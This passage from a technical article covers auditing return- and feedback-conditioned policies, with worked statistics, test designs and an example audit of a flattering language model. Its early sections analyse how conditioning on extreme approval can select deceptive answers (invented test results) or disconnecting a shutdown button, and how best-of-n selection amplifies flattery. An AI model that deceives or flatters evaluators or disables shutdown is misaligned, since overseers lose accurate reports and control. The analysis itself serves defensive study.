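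Luo and colleagues' feedback-conditional policy could use such labels directly, since it accepts a written comment as its target. But a specific question only helps if the evaluator can judge the answer. Someone who can't check a medical claim will probably judge it by how convincing it sounds. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend asking people to explain their preferences, which could at least reveal the basis for them. They also recommend collecting data in which the developer deliberately varies one trait at a time. Crome is the closest test of naming the quality, but it used a language model instead of people to choose the qualities and judge the edits. Its results also concern reward models, so they show that the labels improved but not how a policy conditioned on them would behave.

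### Asking for near-perfect approval

A policy conditioned on very high approval may learn to deceive the evaluator, for example by inventing a test result, even if deception was as rare as one response in 1,000 in the data.

| Target | Chance for an honest response | Chance for a misleading one | Misleading share after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 50% | 90% | 0.2% |
| 9 or more | 5% | 80% | 1.6% |
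| 10 | 0.01% | 50% | 83% |

By Bayes' rule, asking for a perfect score selects the responses that cheat if honest work almost never earns one.

The same formula supports a more reassuring reply, which is that a conditioned policy doesn't maximise its chance of success. With a target of 7, a policy that did would always mislead the evaluator, because that gives a 90% chance of success instead of 50%. The conditioned policy misleads the evaluator in only about one in 550 responses.

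The same problem appears in a thought experiment about a shutdown button. An opponent has a 1% chance of pressing a button that ends the player's game in failure, but the player can disconnect it first without penalty. If 1% of players in the data disconnect the button, and players otherwise do equally well, those who disconnect it make up 1.01% of the winners. A policy conditioned on winning therefore hardly ever disconnects the button, although doing so always improves its chances of winning.

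This protection depends on the target and on the obstacle. If the opponent almost always presses the button, or if no one can reach the requested score while leaving it connected, nearly every success involves disconnecting it, and the policy will learn to do the same. The formula gives no answer for a score higher than any in the data. In that case the network might continue the ordinary behaviour of good players, or it might have learned enough about the game to infer that such a score requires disconnecting the button.

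Repeated conditioning also gradually removes the protection. Each round of conditioning on a score of 7 or more multiplies the odds of a misleading response by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so misleading responses are in the majority after 12 rounds. With the shutdown button, the advantage is so small that reaching a majority would take more than 450 rounds.

Selecting the best of many responses is another way of asking for extreme approval, and a trial with few candidates can be falsely reassuring. Shapira and colleagues prove that the highest scores increasingly determine the result as the number of candidates grows. Suppose a model writes honest and flattering responses equally often. Honest ones always score 6, while flattering ones score 9 a tenth of the time and 3 otherwise. If the developer keeps the best of five responses, 24% of those kept are flattering, down from 50%. With 30 candidates the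 share is 79%, and with 100 it is more than 99%.

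## Testing whether a trained policy is competent or lucky

A small trial can fail to reveal flattery, and it can just as easily make a lucky policy look skilled. No single test separates skill from luck, so an auditor needs several, such as varying the target outcome, rerunning the policy with new random draws, checking what can be inferred about chance events from the label, and measuring how much training changed the policy. If people or models supplied the label, the auditor needs to test them too.

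### Plot the achieved average against the target

The auditor gives the policy a range of targets, runs it many times with each, and plots the average return against the target. For a consistent policy, the points lie on the diagonal. The plot for a policy trained on single-run returns in the slot-machine game departs sharply from that line.

| Target | Achieved average | Achieved minus target |
|---|---|---|
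| −15 | −5 | +10 |
| −6 | −2.5 | +3.5 |
| 1 | −0.17 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −5 | −10 |

The policy can't repeat the luck in its training data, good or bad, so it beats the low targets and misses the high ones. A shortfall that grows towards the top of the target range suggests that the best runs in the data were lucky. If the policy falls short of a target the developer plans to use, and sampling error can't explain the gap, it fails the test.

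Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, used seven evenly spaced targets between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of the returns in the data. For simulated walking robots, they ran 100 episodes per target with each of three trained copies. Their score is the average absolute difference between an episode's return and the target. This score is unsuitable when outcomes depend on chance. For example, a courier policy that always takes the ring road averages exactly 1.25 points, but with a target of 1.25 its error would be 0.75 because its return varies from morning to morning. The auditor should average the returns first and then compare that average with the target.

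Before blaming luck, the auditor should rule out three other causes of a gap.

**The target may be missing from the data.** *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that training doesn't constrain what a policy does when the target is far above anything in the data. *You Can't Count on Luck* therefore plots the distribution of training labels behind the results and shades the targets outside it. The remaining target can also fall outside the data partway through a run. If the courier's first parcel is late, the target is still 2 with only one parcel left, and no driver ever achieved that from there.

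**The policy may ignore the target.** Tanaka and colleagues found that a Decision Transformer controlling a four-legged robot far exceeded every target they gave it, in a task with very little luck. The network gave the target almost no attention. Their redesigned network cut the average error from 23.2 to 3.5, with targets on a scale from 0 to 100. A simple check is to hold the situation fixed, change the target and see whether the action probabilities change. In the slot-machine game they change completely, so inattention to the target can't explain that gap.

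Ignoring the target can also make a policy look robust. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a simple return-conditioned network trained on low-quality data performed much worse when the target was too high, while a Decision Transformer's performance stayed steady. The transformer also got worse with overly high targets when the researchers made the target harder to ignore by merging it with the situation in the input.

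**The policy may have had too little data.** Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the gap for nearly deterministic tasks. One part of the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training runs, and a small bias remains. Twenty times as much data should shrink the first part by a factor of about 4.5. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, increasing the training data from 5% of a dataset to all five million steps left the return-conditioned policy's performance unchanged, while ESPER's came closer to its target. If the gap remains after that much extra data, it probably comes from luck, provided the policy responds to the target.

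Wachi and colleagues also tested policies that take a second target, a limit on harm such as damage. Some policies exceeded the limit, some stayed needlessly far below it, and some did both at different settings. The auditor should therefore plot harm separately from reward.

### Rerun the policy with fresh luck

The achieved averages are more reliable when they come from more runs. Each run needs new chance events, because reusing the traffic from a good morning would preserve the luck in it. The behaviour policy should be tested under the same conditions, since a trained policy can miss its target and still outperform the behaviour policy.

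Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test questions needed to compare two language models. If all runs start from the same situation, it becomes

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)}{\delta^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs per policy, $\delta$ is the difference to detect, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two policies' returns. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. Telling success rates of 0.505 and 0.495 apart then takes

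$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times(0.25+0.25)}{0.01^2}\approx39{,}000$$

runs for each policy. The courier firm would need about 34,000 mornings per policy to confirm that its average had risen from 1.30 to 1.32 points. That is 93 years of deliveries, so the firm would need a simulator or a bigger improvement.

Tests can also miss rare events. About 37% of 100-run tests will miss a jackpot or disaster that has a 1% chance per run, since $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$. For example, a policy that earns 10 points 99% of the time and otherwise loses 2,000 averages −10.1 points per run. Yet in 37% of 100-run tests it earns 10 points on every run, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% event at least once, and about 3,000 for a one-in-1,000 event.

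The runs also need to be independent. Miller found that accounting for many questions being about the same passage tripled the standard errors for one reading test. The firm would learn little about other mornings from 100 vans on one snowy morning. Shared conditions are useful for comparing policies, though. If both policies face the same starting situations and their returns have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them pair by pair halves the number of runs needed.

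Miller advises against making a language model's choices less random just to reduce noise in a test, because that changes the model. It could also hide gambling. Asked for a return of 1, the slot-machine policy takes the sure point two thirds of the time and gambles otherwise. If the auditor makes it always choose its most likely action, it earns 1 every time. The same change would make the courier policy do worse, because it would always take the ring road and average 1.25.

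Testing many targets makes false alarms and false successes more likely. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30%. If all seven targets have a true success rate of 50%, the best of them will score about 57% on average in tests of 100 runs, so the auditor should retest that target with new runs. The same problem affects published rankings. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing language models, reports that a third of the gaps between adjacent entries on one leaderboard were not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

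The policy fails this test if it does worse than the behaviour policy, or if the test was large enough to detect a worthwhile gain and none appeared. If the test was too small to detect such a gain, the result is inconclusive. A pass doesn't show why the policy improved, and it applies only to conditions like those in the test.

### Check whether the label reveals luck

The auditor trains one network to predict the next situation from the history and the action, and a second to make the same prediction with the label as an extra input. If the second network predicts more accurately on runs held out of training, the label contains information about luck.

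In the slot-machine game, giving a perfect predictor the run's return lowers its average penalty from 0.46 to 0. Giving it the average return for the chosen action instead leaves the penalty at 0.46, so the average return passes the test as a label.

Both networks need the whole history, because the theorem about reliable targets depends on it. They should also predict the reward, as Yang and colleagues' constraints require.

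*You Can't Count on Luck* reports an experiment on how such leaks affect performance. The researchers trained several versions of ESPER on the slot-machine game with different settings and compared each version's returns with the penalty of its dynamics model. Versions whose labels helped the model predict the machines' results had lower returns. This agrees with the theory, but the game has only one move, and the settings could have affected performance in other ways. In a different task, a low penalty might only mean that the environment is predictable, so the auditor should check how much the label improves the model's predictions.

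A weak predictor can miss a leak. To check for this, the auditor can give the predictor each run's actual return as the label, which should reveal luck in any task where luck affects the return. If the predictions don't improve, the test is too weak to show that any other label is free of leaks.

The test can't detect whether the drivers relied on information missing from the log, such as the traffic report, and only new runs would reveal that problem.

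A leak means that the developer shouldn't treat the target as a promise, although the policy may still be better than the old one.

### Measure how far the policy moved

For Russo's check, the auditor takes $N$ successful runs held out of training and averages the total chi-squared divergence between the trained policy $\pi_+$ and the behaviour policy $\beta$:

$$\hat\Gamma=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi_+(a\mid s_t^{(i)})-\beta(a\mid s_t^{(i)})\big)^2}{\beta(a\mid s_t^{(i)})}.$$

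The sum must cover every action available at each step. Using only the recorded action gives a biased result, because successful runs contain more of the actions that $\pi_+$ favours. For the courier, this shortcut gives 0.042 instead of 0.033.

For an exactly trained policy, this number is the relative gain from changing one decision at a time, so the courier firm can decide whether 3.3% is worth testing. The policy fails if the number is below the smallest gain that would justify using the policy.

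A large movement is harder to interpret because it measures improvement only on the label used in training. In the slot-machine game, asking for a return of 1 gives a movement of 0.67 and raises the average return, while asking for 5 gives a movement of 2 and lowers the average.

Training noise also counts as movement. For the two nearly equal arms, the exact policy has a movement of 0.0001. If only 50 successes determine the new policy, chance produces a movement of about 0.02, which would wrongly suggest a 2% gain. Russo lists how this measure behaves in realistic training as an open question, so a large value is a reason to run more tests, not evidence of competence by itself.

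### Change the evaluator, then change one trait

When the label comes from feedback, fresh runs can show that a policy earns more praise, but not that its answers are better. A second evaluator, whose feedback was not used in training, should therefore judge answers from the old and new policies without knowing which policy wrote them. If the gain disappears, the policy has probably learned the first evaluator's quirks. If it remains, both evaluators may share a bias, as the three language models that favoured sycophantic responses did. An answer key or an expert who can check the facts is better than another evaluator of the same kind.

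An auditor can identify the evaluator's quirk by editing the answers. The auditor adds flattery to some answers without changing their content, and corrects errors in others without changing their tone. The original evaluator then judges each answer before and after the edit. Detecting a ten-percentage-point change in the praise rate takes about 200 before-and-after pairs if the two verdicts have a correlation of 0.5. People should check the edits, since a rewrite meant to add flattery may also make an answer vaguer.

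The policy fails this test if the evaluator praises an irrelevant trait and the policy uses that trait more than the behaviour policy did. An evaluator's bias does no harm until the policy exploits it, but another round of training might teach the policy to do so. The test only covers traits that the auditor thinks to edit.

### An audit from start to verdict

The language model from the earlier example can give answers that are correct, pleasing, both or neither. Its developer has trained it on the answers that earned praise and wants to use it for factual questions. For simplicity, we assume that training was exact and that the measured rates equal the expected ones.

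The auditor conditions the model first on praise and then on criticism. The model receives praise 61% of the time in the first case and 41% in the second, so it responds to the target. But conditioning on praise sets a target of 100%, and 61% falls far short of that.

Next, the auditor collects 1,000 new answers from each model, using questions that neither has seen. Praise rises from 51% to 61%. The margin of error is about four points, so the improvement in praise is real.

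The leak test finds no leak in the text itself, because every action there has one fixed result. When the predictor predicts the evaluator's verdict, its penalty falls from 0.59 to 0 once it sees the label, because the label is the verdict. The label therefore includes the luck of which evaluator judged the answer and on what day, which is why the model can't earn praise every time.

If we treat each kind of answer as one action, the policy's movement is 0.19. This predicts a 19% relative rise in praise, which matches the rise from 51% to 61%. Training worked as intended, but all the results so far are about praise.

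The auditor then uses an answer key, and a second evaluator who ignores how pleasing an answer is.

| Measure | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Praise from the original evaluators | 51% | 61% |
| Praise from the second evaluator | 45% | 51% |
| Correct answers | 30% | 41% |
| Pleasing answers | 50% | 65% |

Part of the gain remains under a different evaluator, so the model did learn something useful. But adding flattery to a wrong answer raises its praise rate from 20% to 60%, exactly as much as correcting the answer does. The trained model also flatters more than the original model, so it fails the test for irrelevant traits.

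The model's higher praise rate isn't luck, but the model is still wrong 59% of the time, so it isn't competent enough for the job. The developer should reject it, ask evaluators only whether each original answer is correct, train a new model on those labels, and audit it the same way.
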